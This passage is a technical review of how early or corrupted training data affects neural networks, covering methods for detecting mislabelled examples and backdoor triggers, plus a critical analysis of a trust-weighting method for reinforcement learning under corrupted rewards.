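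In one experiment, researchers trained networks for 700 epochs on partly altered data and then for 800 on the full, correct set. To measure how useful the features from the first phase were, they froze them and retrained only the last layer on correct labels. When this gave a test accuracy of about 30%, the first phase did little harm to the final network, but when it gave about 60%, final performance dropped markedly. Later training seems to replace nearly useless features but keep mediocre ones.

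In a further experiment, Igl and colleagues trained a new network for 1,000 epochs to copy the damaged network's answers on the training images. The copy reached the test accuracy of an ordinary run, so the damaged network's answers were good enough to learn from, and the fault lay in its internal features. This is perhaps the best support for the idea behind lock-in, that a network can give the right answers on its training data while something inside it remains impaired. But they identified the impairment through errors on new images, and the digit network is not known to make such errors.

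### Harm from correct data

The growing-dataset condition resembles a common practice called warm-starting, in which developers continue training an old network when new data arrives. In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, Ash and Adams (2019) trained networks on half of a dataset until they converged, then on the full dataset, and compared them with networks trained on the full dataset from random weights. Both fitted the training data equally well, but the warm-started networks usually did worse on held-out images.

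In their runs with the same optimizer, learning rate and batch size as the digit experiment, a three-layer fully connected network reached 36.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after a warm start and 39.4% from random weights. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, it reached 69.4% after a warm start and 76.7% from random weights. Logistic regression, which has no hidden layer, lost almost no accuracy from a warm start. For a larger convolutional network, training for a few epochs on the first half of the data was enough to lower its final accuracy.

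Ash and Adams also found a way to largely remove the loss of accuracy. Before each new round of training, they multiplied all the weights by a number below 1 and added a little random noise. Shrinking the weights of the last layer makes the output probabilities more even, so entropy rises, while in simple networks the most probable answer stays the same. The remedy's success doesn't show that low entropy caused the loss, because the procedure changes every layer. Ash and Adams point out that shrinking also rebalances the gradients, which after a warm start are much larger for new examples than for familiar ones.

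Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, questions how permanent this damage is. He reproduced the damage in the main blur experiment, then tried resetting the learning rate to its original high value when the clean data arrived. The reset nearly closed the gap left by degraded images and fully closed the gap left by warm-starting. In these experiments the learning rate had been shrinking by 3% per epoch, so networks that received clean data late could change only in small steps. A low learning rate can therefore make damage look irreversible when larger steps would undo most of it.

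Pawlak also degraded the images of only some classes during the early phase. Overall accuracy stayed high, but the finished networks often confused the affected classes with others, including classes whose images had always been clean. The unaffected classes were not confused with one another in this way. This is the closest parallel to what Zhang and colleagues suspect, because overall accuracy looks normal and the damage is local. Pawlak found the damage with a confusion matrix, which counts how often the network gives each answer for each true class. This method requires correct test labels but no entropy record.

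### Early experience in reinforcement learning

Researchers in reinforcement learning call a similar problem primacy bias. *A Forget-and-Grow Strategy for Deep Reinforcement Learning Scaling in Continuous Control* (2025) defines it as a policy overfitting to early experience as the agent's data grows, and traces the concept to a 2022 paper by Nikishin and colleagues, who proposed resetting the network so that it relearns without its old weights. Resets are risky when mistakes are dangerous. In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025), agents with resets failed significantly more often during training. The same paper describes how early penalties can discourage exploration, so that the agent collects less varied data and early experience influences it even more.

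Igl and colleagues addressed the problem by repeatedly training a new network to imitate the current agent and then replacing the agent with it. In the video game Climber, this raised scores on unseen levels but not on the training levels, so the damage had again not shown in training performance. Falzari and Sabatelli (2025), in *Fisher-Guided Selective Forgetting*, use the Fisher trace to track primacy bias in simulated control tasks. They find phases of memorisation and reorganisation in it, much as Achille and colleagues did for images, and their method, which uses Fisher information to alter the weights, improved performance. In all this work, the harm comes from narrow or unrepresentative early experience and does not require false rewards.

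Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, first trained a classifier on MNIST with correct labels but very unequal numbers of each digit. They then continued training it by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for the right digit and 0 otherwise. As a control, they ran the same reinforcement learning from random weights.

They measure damage by coverage, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. For a single image, coverage is 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the probability of the correct digit. Coverage can reveal harmful confidence that accuracy misses. Suppose two networks assign the highest probability to "8" for a picture of a 3, but one gives "3" a probability of 0.1 and the other 0.001. Both have zero accuracy on this image, but with ten samples, the first has a coverage of 65% and the second 1%.

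Coverage shrank in the networks with unequal early data but not in the controls. When later training concentrated on the rare digits, coverage improved at first and then declined, because the networks forgot the common ones. The more unequal the early data, the longer the networks took to master the rare digits. The early labels were all correct, so the result from Nguyen and colleagues is another case of correct data leaving a lasting effect.

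### A design that could detect lock-in

To test lock-in properly, an experimenter could keep the digits, the network and the 20,000 steps, and compare the original schedule with four others:

- **Clean control:** all labels are correct from the first step.
- **Random corruption:** for the first 6,000 steps, each 3 and each 5 gets a randomly chosen wrong digit, drawn again every time the image appears.
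- **Late corruption:** every 3 carries the label 8 and every 5 the label 6, but only from step 7,000 to step 13,000.
- **Missing digits:** for the first 6,000 steps the network sees no 3s or 5s, and all its labels are correct.

Each schedule needs perhaps ten runs with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the starting weights and the order of the images. Runs with the same seed should begin from the same weights and, where the schedules allow, use the same batches. Clean runs of 14,000 steps would also help, because the original network trained on correct labels for only that many steps.

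The experimenter should record entropy separately for each digit on a fixed set of test images. If lock-in occurs, entropy on the 3s and 5s should stay below the clean control's by more than the normal variation between seeds, even after accuracy on those digits is equal. If the two entropy curves meet within a few hundred steps of the switch and stay together, the lock-in claim fails for this network.

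Calibration would show whether a difference in entropy matters. If a network is right on 95% of the 3s but gives its answers an average probability of 0.99, it is overconfident by four percentage points, and comparing it with the clean control would show how much of that is normal. The comparison needs several seeds because MNIST has only about 1,000 test images of each digit, so one percentage point is ten images, and two healthy networks could differ by that much. Retraining only the last layer on the features from step 6,000, as Igl and colleagues did, would show whether the hidden layer's features were already enough to distinguish a 3 from an 8.

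Computing the AUROC for the clean control, with the original split between the first 6,000 steps and the rest, gives the score that time alone produces. If that score is 0.81 or higher, the published figure is no evidence that entropy detected the false labels. Late corruption is a harder and fairer test, because a useful signal would have to distinguish steps 7,000 to 13,000 from the clean steps on both sides. Entropy should easily detect the random labels if the experimenter moves them to those steps, since they keep it high for as long as they last. The consistent labels may cause only a brief rise at each switch.

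Like the original run, the runs with missing digits contain no label 3 or 5 for 6,000 steps, but all their labels are correct. If they end with the same unusual entropy on 3s and 5s as the mislabelled runs, the entropy reflects a gap in the network's early training, and a developer could not conclude from it that any labels had been wrong.

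## Finding bad examples from how a model learns them

Entropy averaged over each batch, as in the digit experiment, can at best show when the training data was bad. A larger body of research tries to identify the bad examples. Researchers log a signal for each training example, usually the loss or something close to it, and compare the examples. All of them go through the same run, so the correctly labelled examples act as a rough control for the mislabelled ones. This makes elapsed time, which could explain the digit experiment's result, much less of a problem. But the comparison only works if a false label conflicts with the labels on similar examples.

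### Why networks learn mislabelled examples late

A network can lower its training loss by learning patterns that many examples share or by memorising individual examples. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, found that networks tend to learn the shared patterns first. They trained a network for one epoch from 100 random starting points. It classified some real images correctly almost every time and others wrongly almost every time, which suggests that it was learning patterns that fit some images better than others. When they replaced the images with random noise, all the examples were about equally hard.

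The gradient of the cross-entropy loss shows why this happens. If a dataset has 100 similar pictures of a 3, 80 are labeled 3, and 20 are labeled as other digits at random, the correct labels have a much larger effect at first. The network starts by giving each digit a probability of about 0.1, so each correct label pushes the score for "3" up by 0.9 and each wrong label pushes it down by 0.1. The pushes total 72 up and 2 down, so the network soon predicts "3" for all 100 pictures, including the 20 with wrong labels.

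When the probability of "3" reaches 0.8, the pushes balance at 16 in each direction. The network can then lower its loss further only by memorising the 20 pictures, using details that set them apart, such as a smudge or a bent stroke. *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (2020) finds the same two stages even in a linear model, where the gradients from correctly labelled examples dominate at first and those from mislabelled examples dominate later.

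At the point of balance, the loss on a picture with the correct label is −ln 0.8, or 0.22. The nine other digits share the remaining 0.2 equally, so the loss on a picture with a wrong label is about 3.81. *Phases of learning dynamics in artificial neural networks* (2021) reports that the losses of correctly and wrongly labelled examples start with the same distribution, separate quickly, and come together again as the network learns the false labels. The small-loss hypothesis is the idea that examples with a consistently small loss probably have correct labels. *ChronoSelect* (2025) describes it as a cornerstone of many methods for training on noisy labels.

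### From a loss to the probability that a label is correct

Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Label Noise Modeling and Loss Correction*, turned the gap in losses into a probability for each label. Their method doesn't need any examples with trusted labels:

1. Train the network until it has learned the common patterns but memorised few errors, then record the cross-entropy loss on every training example.
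2. Divide every loss by the largest one, so that all the values lie between 0 and 1.
3. Fit a mixture of two beta distributions to these values, one for a group with low losses and one for a group with high losses. A beta distribution has a density proportional to ℓ^(α−1) (1 − ℓ)^(β−1), where ℓ is the loss and α and β set the shape.
4. For each example, use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that its loss belongs to the low-loss group, and treat this as the probability that its label is correct.

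The third step does its fitting by expectation–maximisation, which alternates between two calculations. The first calculates the probability that each loss belongs to each group. The second uses these probabilities as weights to update the size of each group and the mean m and variance s² of its losses, then sets α = m(m(1 − m)/s² − 1) and β = α(1 − m)/m. Arazo and colleagues run at most ten rounds.

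Suppose the low-loss group ends up with 70% of the examples, a mean of 0.2 and a variance of 0.0145. The formulas then give α = 2 and β = 8, and the density is 72ℓ(1 − ℓ)⁷. If the high-loss group has α = 4 and β = 2, its density is 20ℓ³(1 − ℓ). At a loss of 0.5, the two densities are 0.28 and 1.25, so the probability that the label is correct is

0.7 × 0.28 / (0.7 × 0.28 + 0.3 × 1.25) = 0.34.

The same calculation gives 0.98 for a loss of 0.2 and less than 0.001 for a loss of 0.8.

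Arazo and colleagues used these probabilities to correct for bad labels during training. The less likely a label was to be correct, the more they replaced it with the network's own prediction. They combined this with mixup, which trains the network on blends of two images and their labels. In one test, they redrew 80% of the labels in CIFAR-10 at random. Ordinary training peaked at 63.3% accuracy but fell to 26.3% by the end because the network memorised the errors. Mixup alone peaked at 71.6% and ended at 46.7%, while the combined method peaked at 86.8% and ended at 86.6%.

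The gain was much smaller on Clothing1M, a collection of a million clothing photographs with real labelling errors. The method reached just over 71%, compared with just over 69% for ordinary training. The errors mostly confuse classes that look alike, and the network, already trained on other photographs, fitted them easily within one epoch. The period in which the losses differ can therefore be very short when the errors are plausible and the network starts with good features.

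The method also works outside image recognition. *Towards Robustness to Label Noise in Text Classification via Noise Modeling* (2021) fits the same kind of mixture to the losses of a text classifier, again after a few epochs of warm-up.

Sorting examples into two groups leaves no place for those that are correctly labelled but hard to learn. *Reliable Mislabel Detection for Video Capsule Endoscopy Data* (2026) therefore fits three groups to the losses on images from swallowed cameras and treats the middle group as difficult but correctly labelled. *LiNC* (2026) also fits three groups, but to a trust value learned for each example. In preliminary experiments with two groups, LiNC changed many correct labels.

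### Forgetting, margin and confidence

An example's loss can fluctuate a lot during training, so other methods summarise its history over the whole run. Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, counted forgetting events, in which the network classifies a training example correctly at one check and wrongly at the next. On MNIST, 91.7% of the examples had no forgetting events in any of five runs, compared with 31.3% on CIFAR-10. The counts were stable across random seeds, with an average correlation of 0.89 between runs.

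Toneva and colleagues then changed 20% of the labels in CIFAR-10 at random. The most forgotten examples were those with false labels, and every example with a false label was either forgotten at least once or never learned. The same images were forgotten much less under their original labels. But correctly labeled images with unusual features were also forgotten many times, so a high count doesn't prove that a label is wrong.

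In *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*, Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020) used the raw scores instead. The margin is the score for the example's label minus the highest score for any other class. It is positive when the label has the highest score and negative when another class does. The area under the margin (AUM) is the average margin over the training epochs. Averaging matters because the margins of a correctly labelled example and a mislabelled one can cross several times during a run, while their running averages separate after a few epochs.

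To choose a cut-off without trusted labels, Pleiss and colleagues move a small random part of the training set into an invented extra class. These examples are deliberately mislabelled, so their AUM values show what to expect from other mislabelled examples in that run. The method flags any other example as mislabelled if its AUM is at or below the 99th percentile of AUM values in the invented class. They stop training before the first reduction in the learning rate to limit memorisation.

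Removing the flagged examples worked very well for random corruption. With 40% of the labels in CIFAR-10 wrong, the test error was 43.3% after ordinary training and 12.5% after training without the flagged examples. A network trained only on the correctly labelled images had an error of 9.7%.

When Pleiss and colleagues instead gave 40% of the images in each class the label of one fixed neighbouring class, the method lowered the error only from 43.7% to 41.3%. The label frequencies explain most of this. A network that matches them gives a picture of a bird a probability of 0.6 for "bird" and 0.4 for "dog", so a bird labelled as a dog has a margin of ln(0.4/0.6), or −0.41. An example in the invented class has a margin of about −1.8, because its label is far rarer. The mislabelled bird therefore has a higher margin than the examples that set the cut-off, and the method keeps it. If the wrong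 labels are spread over nine classes, the mislabelled bird's margin is about −2.6, which is clearly suspicious. When only 20% of the labels were changed, the method still detected the fixed-neighbour errors well, partly because the 99th percentile sets a high cut-off.

On datasets without added errors, whether cleaning helps can depend on the method. Pleiss and colleagues ran a version of the loss-mixture method without mixup on the original CIFAR-10. It flagged 15.5% of the images, and test error was 10.0%, compared with 8.1% after ordinary training. AUM flagged 3.0%, with an error of 7.9%. On WebVision50, about 100,000 images labelled by the web searches that found them, AUM flagged 17.8% and lowered the error from 21.4% to 19.8%.

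A third method, dataset cartography, places each example on a map with two coordinates. Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, recorded p_e, the probability that the network gives to the example's label at the end of epoch e. Over E epochs, the coordinates are

- confidence, μ = (1/E) Σ p_e, and
- variability, σ = √[(1/E) Σ (p_e − μ)²].

An example with high confidence and low variability is easy to learn. If both are low, the network gives the label a low probability throughout training, and Swayamdipta and colleagues expected to find labeling errors among these examples. They tested this on WinoGrande, a set of about 40,000 sentences in which a model must choose which of two names or nouns fills a gap. After they flipped 1% of the labels, a simple classifier that used only confidence identified the flipped labels perfectly in a balanced test. The test was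 easy because they had flipped labels only on examples that were originally easy to learn.

They then applied the classifier to the original data and checked samples by hand without seeing the labels. In WinoGrande, 67% of the examples the classifier flagged were mislabelled or ambiguous, compared with 13% of those it passed. In SNLI, a larger set of sentence pairs, the figures were 76% and 4%. These figures include ambiguous examples, so the share with definite errors is lower.

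Variability matters for the entropy proposal because, like the variance of the entropy trajectory, it measures fluctuation over training. A classifier that used only variability had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 70%. If that score refers to the flipped labels, a classifier that flagged every example in a balanced test would get 67%. High variability was even a sign of useful data, so a developer who discarded examples because the network's answers fluctuated would have lost the most valuable ones. A network trained on the most variable third of WinoGrande scored 87.6% on a related test set, while one trained on all of it scored 86.0%.

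### Recent tests and realistic errors

*LiLAW* (2025) compares these methods on CIFAR-100 after replacing half the labels at random. The table shows how well each method identified the false labels early in training and somewhat later.

| Method | AUROC at epoch 3 | AUROC at epoch 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the margin | 0.968 | 0.964 |
| Dataset cartography | 0.500 | 0.699 |
| Forgetting events | 0.500 | 0.578 |

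An example can hardly be learned and forgotten within three epochs, so forgetting events have little time to accumulate. The low early score for cartography is more surprising, since the mean probability of the label should already be informative. That score may depend on how the comparison combined the method's two coordinates into one number. Experiments by Pleiss and colleagues showed that random labels on half of the images are the most favourable case for AUM.

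*Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025) makes a broader comparison, using images and tables of data with both artificial and real label errors. Each method flags as many examples as there are false labels, and its score is the share of false labels it misses. No method was best everywhere, but the most reliable one averaged the network's probabilities over all epochs and then calculated the margin from the averages. Scoring each example with a network that never trained on it prevents memorisation but takes several training runs, and for most methods it didn't help consistently.

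Human errors are harder to find than random ones. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) collected human labels for the CIFAR images and found that networks memorised the false labels more easily than artificial errors when both were equally common. People tend to mislabel misleading or ambiguous pictures, so a network can find features that support the wrong label. The loss on such an example falls sooner, which leaves less time to detect the error.

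Changes to the training or to the network's probabilities can widen the gap between correct and false labels. *Hard Samples, Bad Labels* (2025) uses loss functions that respond less to examples the network strongly disagrees with. In a test on CIFAR-100 with 10% false labels, these loss functions separated the AUM values of correct and false labels more clearly than cross-entropy did. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) calibrates the models that supply the scores. Both methods address the risk that a network becomes confident in a false label during training.

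### Loss compared with entropy

Unlike prediction entropy, all of these training-data methods use the label. The difference is large for the examples that matter most. Every image in the table shows a 3, and the network splits nearly all of the probability between "3" and "8".

| Situation | Probability of "3" | Label | Loss | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy image, correct label | 0.99 | 3 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
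| Easy image, false label | 0.99 | 8 | 4.61 | 0.06 |
| Hard image, correct label | 0.60 | 3 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| False label, after memorisation | 0.01 | 8 | 0.01 | 0.06 |

Only the loss flags the false label in the second row. Entropy flags the hard image instead, though its label is correct. Once the model has memorised the false label, neither number shows the error, and only a record from earlier in training could.

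Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images*, come closest to a direct comparison. They tracked the entropy of a network's predictions on each training image as it learned to classify medical images, including photographs of skin lesions and retinas. Early in training, entropy was similar for correctly labelled and mislabelled images. Later, average entropy fell steadily for the correctly labelled images but stayed high for the mislabelled ones.

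This agrees with the account of early learning. At first, the network gives similar images the same probabilities whatever their labels, so their entropy is also the same. As it begins to memorise a false label, it raises the probability of that label while the shared pattern still favours the correct one, which keeps the entropy high. Entropy can therefore detect mislabelled examples only while the network is memorising their labels, whereas the loss differs between correctly labelled and mislabelled examples as soon as the network has learned the shared pattern.

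Li and colleagues found that entropy alone was not enough to separate mislabelled images from hard images with correct labels. In their example, a correctly labelled mole and a mole mislabelled as melanoma have almost indistinguishable entropy curves. The difference was in the network's predictions, which usually disagreed with false labels throughout training but matched the correct labels on hard images some of the time.

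They therefore made the entropy positive when the network's most probable answer matches the label and negative when it doesn't. Their signed entropy integral is the sum of these values over all epochs, and a strongly negative total suggests a false label. They tested it on random label errors, errors modelled on a classifier's mistakes, and real errors in chest X-ray labels, and report that it outperformed existing methods.

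The sign depends on the label, so this method's success doesn't show that entropy can detect bad examples without labels. Signed entropy also has a weakness that the loss doesn't share. When the network is 99% sure that an image labelled 8 is a 3, the signed entropy is only −0.06. When it is 60% sure, the value is −0.67, even though the evidence against the label is weaker. The method works best when the network stays uncertain about examples with false labels, as it did on the medical images. Unsigned entropy, unlike the loss, can also be computed for examples that have no labels.

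### Selective prediction from training checkpoints

Other work uses the course of training to judge new inputs. In selective prediction, a model answers only when it is likely to be right. In *Selective Prediction via Training Dynamics*, Rabanser, Thudi and colleagues (2025) make this decision using checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved during training. The system runs each new input through every checkpoint and the final network, and declines to answer if late checkpoints still disagree with the final answer.

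An earlier version of the work, *Selective Classification Via Neural Network Training Dynamics* (Rabanser, Thudi and colleagues, 2022), gives two ways to score the instability. The simpler score is 1 − t^k, where t is the time of the last checkpoint that disagrees with the final answer, measured from 0 at the start of training to 1 at the end, and k is between 0 and 1. With k = 1, an input whose last disagreement came at t = 0.2 scores 0.8, and one at t = 0.9 scores 0.1. The system answers only if the score is above a chosen threshold. Because one late disagreement may be an accident, the second score averages over the disagreeing checkpoints, and it worked better.

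The 2022 paper measures the share of test inputs that each method can answer at a fixed error rate. At 1% error on CIFAR-10, the averaged checkpoint score answered 86.4% of inputs, compared with 79.1% for a method that uses only the final network's highest probability. At 0.5% error on photographs of house numbers, they answered 88.1% and 70.0%. Methods that change how the network trains came much closer to the checkpoint score's results, and one did slightly better on pictures of cats and dogs. The 2025 version also covers regression and time series, and reports better results than earlier methods.

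This supports part of the argument by Zhang and colleagues. The score doesn't use labels, and the history of the network's answers contains information that its final confidence doesn't. But the experiments measure whether the final network is right about a test input, not whether its training data was true. Like the networks in an ensemble, the checkpoints all learn from the same labels, so consistently wrong labels can make them agree on a wrong answer.

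### Planted triggers

Some bad data, including the images altered in a backdoor attack, has an unusually low loss from early in training. In such an attack, someone adds a trigger, such as a white square in one corner, to a small share of the training images and labels all the altered images with the same class. The trained network behaves normally on ordinary images but predicts the attacker's chosen class whenever the square is present.

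Networks learn random errors slowly because the errors share no pattern, but they often learn triggers like this one faster than normal data because the trigger looks the same every time. If 600 of the 60,000 images in MNIST have the square and the label 8, all 600 push the weights connected to those pixels in the same direction. Handwritten 8s vary, so the network can reach a low loss on the altered images before it has learned to recognise all the real 8s.

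A detector that looks for high losses would then accept the wrong examples. In the earlier mixture example, an altered image with a normalised loss of 0.02 would get a probability above 0.999 of having a correct label. Its margin would be large and positive, its confidence high and its variability low, and the network might never forget it. Its entropy would also fall early and stay low.

To find triggers, a developer has to look at the examples with the lowest losses in the first few epochs. Many of these will be ordinary images that are easy to learn, so a low loss alone doesn't show that an example is poisoned. A feature that appears on many of the fastest-learned examples of one class, but rarely elsewhere, is stronger evidence. The developer can cover that feature and check whether the network's prediction changes.

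This check works best when the trigger is simple and the network learns it quickly. A faint or variable trigger may take as long to learn as ordinary features, and its examples would then have unremarkable losses. The falsely labeled examples in the digit experiment would also have unremarkable losses, because learning to label every 3 as "8" is about as hard as learning to label it correctly. A search for unusually slow or fast learning would probably miss both kinds of bad example.

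## Reinforcement learning: policy entropy as part of a trust weight

A reinforcement-learning agent collects new experience as it learns, rather than training on a fixed set of labelled examples whose losses a developer could compare. PPO normally discards that experience after one round of training. In *Learning to Trust Experience*, Zhang and colleagues still try to judge individual experiences by watching how the agent's policy changes. This judgement affects training, whereas in their digit experiment they only logged entropy.

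### The Monitor–Trust–Regulator method

An experience consists of a state, the action the agent took there, the reward and the next state. The method's name comes from its three parts. The monitor describes each experience with three statistics over the 50 most recent updates:

- **Policy drift** is how much the action probabilities in that state change between updates, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.
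- **Action consensus** is how consistently the policy prefers the same action there.
- **Entropy variance** is how much the policy entropy fluctuates.

Every 1,000 environment steps, the trust estimator fits a mixture of two Gaussians to these statistics, one for a stable group of experiences and one for an unstable group. An experience's trust, w, is the probability that it belongs to the stable group.

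The regulator multiplies the experience's loss by w, so an experience with a trust of 0.5 has half its normal effect on the gradient. All weights start at 1. Trust can recover after it falls because the estimator keeps refitting the mixture.

The idea is that unreliable rewards push the policy in conflicting directions, while truthful ones let it settle on how to act in a given state. This fits random corruption well, but a false rule that never changes also pushes the policy in a consistent direction.

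The paper gives no rule for deciding which group is the stable one. A two-part mixture also splits the experiences even when every reward is true, so some truthful ones would lose weight. And a simulated robot almost never returns to exactly the same state, so a new experience has no history of its own. A program could create one by running the last 50 versions of the policy on each new state, but Zhang and colleagues don't say whether theirs does.

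They also don't say what counts as an update. If it means a full round of PPO training, and the agent collects the common 2,048 steps per round, their runs of 300,000 steps have about 146 rounds, and a window of 50 rounds covers about a third of a run. They report that trust became noisy when they refitted the mixture too often and slow to respond when they refitted it too rarely, but they give no figures.

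### A worked update

Suppose the mixture puts 60% of experiences in the stable group and 40% in the unstable one. The table gives invented values for one experience and for the two groups, with standard deviations in brackets.

| | Policy drift | Action consensus | Entropy variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| This experience | 0.03 | 0.7 | 0.002 |
| Stable group | 0.01 (0.01) | 0.9 (0.1) | 0.002 (0.002) |
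| Unstable group | 0.05 (0.02) | 0.5 (0.2) | 0.006 (0.002) |

If the statistics vary independently within each group, the density of a group at this point is proportional to exp(−½ Σ z²) / Π σ. Here z is each statistic's distance from its group mean in standard deviations, and σ is that statistic's standard deviation in the group.

For the stable group, the three distances are 2, −2 and 0, and the density is e⁻⁴ / (0.01 × 0.1 × 0.002), or about 9,160. For the unstable group, they are −1, 1 and −2, and the density is e⁻³ / (0.02 × 0.2 × 0.002), or about 6,220. The trust is therefore

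w = 0.6 × 9,160 / (0.6 × 9,160 + 0.4 × 6,220) = 0.69.

Without entropy variance, the same calculation gives 0.23. The policy has drifted a lot in this state and its preferred action has varied, which suggests the unstable group. The steady entropy multiplies the odds of the stable group by e², or about 7.4.

If the experience has an advantage of 2 and the policy hasn't changed since the agent collected it, the experience normally contributes 2 to the quantity that PPO maximises. With a trust of 0.69, it contributes 1.38, and its gradient is also multiplied by 0.69.

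### Results on simulated robots

Zhang and colleagues ran their main test on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that earns reward for running forward. With probability 0.3, they replaced the true reward with a random number from the range of rewards seen in clean training. They trained each method with five random seeds and tested the policy every 10,000 steps with its random exploration switched off.

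| Method | Mean return | Spread | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO alone | 804.6 | 136.6 | 383.1 |
| PPO with trust from policy drift | 836.5 | 77.6 | 710.7 |
| PPO with trust from policy drift and entropy variance | 854.4 | 103.3 | 633.5 |

The last row is the paper's main result. Its label lists only drift and entropy, so the method behind it seems not to have included action consensus.

The mean return rose by 49.8, or about 6%. If the spread is the standard deviation across the five seeds, the standard error of this difference is √((136.6² + 103.3²)/5), or about 77, so a gain of this size could easily be due to chance. The improvement in the worst case, from 383.1 to 633.5, looks more impressive.

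But the paper is inconsistent about what these numbers are. One caption describes the spread as variation across seeds at the final test, while another describes the same values as statistics over the last ten tests. The worst case, 383.1, is 3.09 standard deviations below the mean. The lowest of five numbers can be at most 1.79 standard deviations below their mean, so the worst case can't be the lowest of the five values used to compute the spread. It may be the lowest of 50 tests, ten from each run. If so, a single bad test of one PPO run could have produced the worst case.

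The paper also gives no return for PPO with uncorrupted rewards, so we can't tell how much the corruption lowered the return or how much of that loss the trust weight prevented. It doesn't test the trust weight on clean rewards either. If the weight helps there too, the benefit comes from steadier training in general and has little to do with false rewards.

The trust weight had a much larger effect in a second experiment. Zhang and colleagues again replaced rewards with probability 0.3, but only when the robot's state was in a chosen region, for instance when one of its coordinates was above a threshold. PPO alone reached a mean return of 1054.0 (spread 181.6), while PPO with the trust weight reached 1914.3 (spread 158.4). If the spread is across five seeds, the difference is about eight times its standard error.

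This is the best evidence for the method, but the paper doesn't report which region it was, how often the robot entered it, or how trust differed inside and outside it. It also doesn't separate the results for drift and entropy in this test, so the large gain isn't evidence for entropy in particular.

The method reportedly also improved the mean and worst-case return on Walker2d, a simulated walking robot, and the average performance on a task where a robot arm pushes an object. The paper gives no numbers for either task.

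### The contribution of entropy

Policy drift alone accounts for 31.9 of the 49.8 points gained on HalfCheetah and gives the lowest spread and the best worst case. Adding entropy variance raises the mean by another 17.9 points, but it increases the spread by a third and lowers the worst case by 77.2 points. Zhang and colleagues describe the effect of entropy variance as "complementary stabilization", which is hard to reconcile with these numbers. They do conclude that policy-level consistency signals should drive the method.

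With five seeds, all of these differences, including the apparent harm, may be noise. No run used entropy variance alone, so the experiment can't show whether entropy would have been enough without drift.

The type of policy may explain why entropy adds so little. HalfCheetah's actions are continuous motor forces, and PPO usually draws each force from a Gaussian distribution with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The entropy of such a policy is

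H = Σ ½ ln(2πe σ²),

summed over the motors. The means don't appear in the formula. With six motors and σ = 0.5 for each, the entropy is 4.35 nats whatever forces the policy prefers. If σ falls to 0.4, the entropy is 3.02.

Many PPO programs for robot control learn one σ for each motor and use it in every state. The entropy and its variance over the last 50 updates are then the same in every state at any given time. They can distinguish stages of training, but not a false reward from true ones collected at the same stage. In the worked example, the factor of 7.4 would apply to every experience from that stage. Policy drift doesn't have this problem, because the policy's means can change in one state and stay the same in another.

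Zhang and colleagues don't say whether their σ depends on the state. If a network calculates σ for each state, entropy variance can differ between experiences, and the objection doesn't apply.

A trust weight that is the same for every experience may not slow training much, because PPO implementations commonly use Adam, which divides the gradient by its recent size. If every weight halves and stays there, the gradient also halves, but Adam soon adjusts and takes steps of nearly the original size. The trust weight therefore has a lasting effect mainly when it differs between experiences.

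### The effect of replacing rewards

The main HalfCheetah test is also a weaker test of misleading data than it seems. Let p be the probability of replacement, r the true reward and m the mean of the random replacements. The expected reward the agent receives is

E[r′] = (1 − p) r + p m.

With p = 0.3, this is 0.7r + 0.3m. In an episode of T steps with a true total reward of G, the expected total is 0.7G + 0.3mT. If every episode has the same length, the second term is the same for all policies, so corruption doesn't change their ranking by expected return. This also holds with discounting, which replaces T with a sum of discount factors that is the same for every policy.

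The standard version of HalfCheetah always runs for 1,000 steps, so this result should apply to it. The replaced rewards make learning noisier and shrink the differences between policies, which can slow training and lower the return after 300,000 steps, but they don't teach the agent a false goal. An improvement from 804.6 to 854.4 would therefore be evidence that the method copes with noise, but not evidence for the paper's harder claim that it can detect systematic deception.

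The ranking can change when episodes end early, as they do in the standard version of Walker2d when the robot falls. Suppose one policy walks for 1,000 steps and earns 1 per step, while another earns 4 per step but falls after 300 steps. Their true returns are 1,000 and 1,200. If the replacements average 2, the expected corrupted returns are 1,300 and 1,020, because the longer episode collects more random rewards. The agent would learn to prefer the worse policy.

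Corruption that depends on the state can make the agent prefer a worse policy even when episodes have a fixed length. For example, one policy might stay in the corrupted region and truly earn 1.2 per step, while another stays outside and earns 1. With replacements that average zero, the first policy appears to earn only 0.84 per step, so the second looks better. This makes the state-dependent experiment more relevant to untrustworthy data than the main one, although the paper doesn't describe the region in enough detail to tell whether the ranking actually changed.

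### Trust during a training run

In three further HalfCheetah experiments, Zhang and colleagues followed the average trust over time:

| Corruption | When it applied | Average trust |
|---|---|---|
| 30% of rewards replaced by random numbers between −1 and 1 | From 30% to 70% of training | Fell, levelled off above zero, then recovered |
| Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5 added to rewards | No separate phases | Rose gradually to a moderate level |
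| Sign of every reward inverted | First 30% of training | Low at first, then recovered |

Zhang and colleagues call the first pattern calibrated skepticism and the second calibrated acceptance. They take the contrast as evidence that the method meets their "Non-Confusion" requirement and can distinguish biased rewards from noisy ones.

The comparison doesn't support that distinction, because replacing rewards also leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. The two kinds of corruption are also similar in size. For a true reward r, the standard deviation of a partly replaced reward is √(0.21r² + 0.1). At r = 0.8, which corresponds to a return of 800 over 1,000 steps, this is 0.48, compared with 0.5 for the Gaussian noise.

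A clearer difference is that the replacements began abruptly, after the agent had learned from clean rewards. They also cut the expected reward by 30%. Trust may have fallen because the rewards changed. An experimenter could check this by adding the Gaussian noise only in the middle of training, or by multiplying the true rewards by 0.7 then without adding noise.

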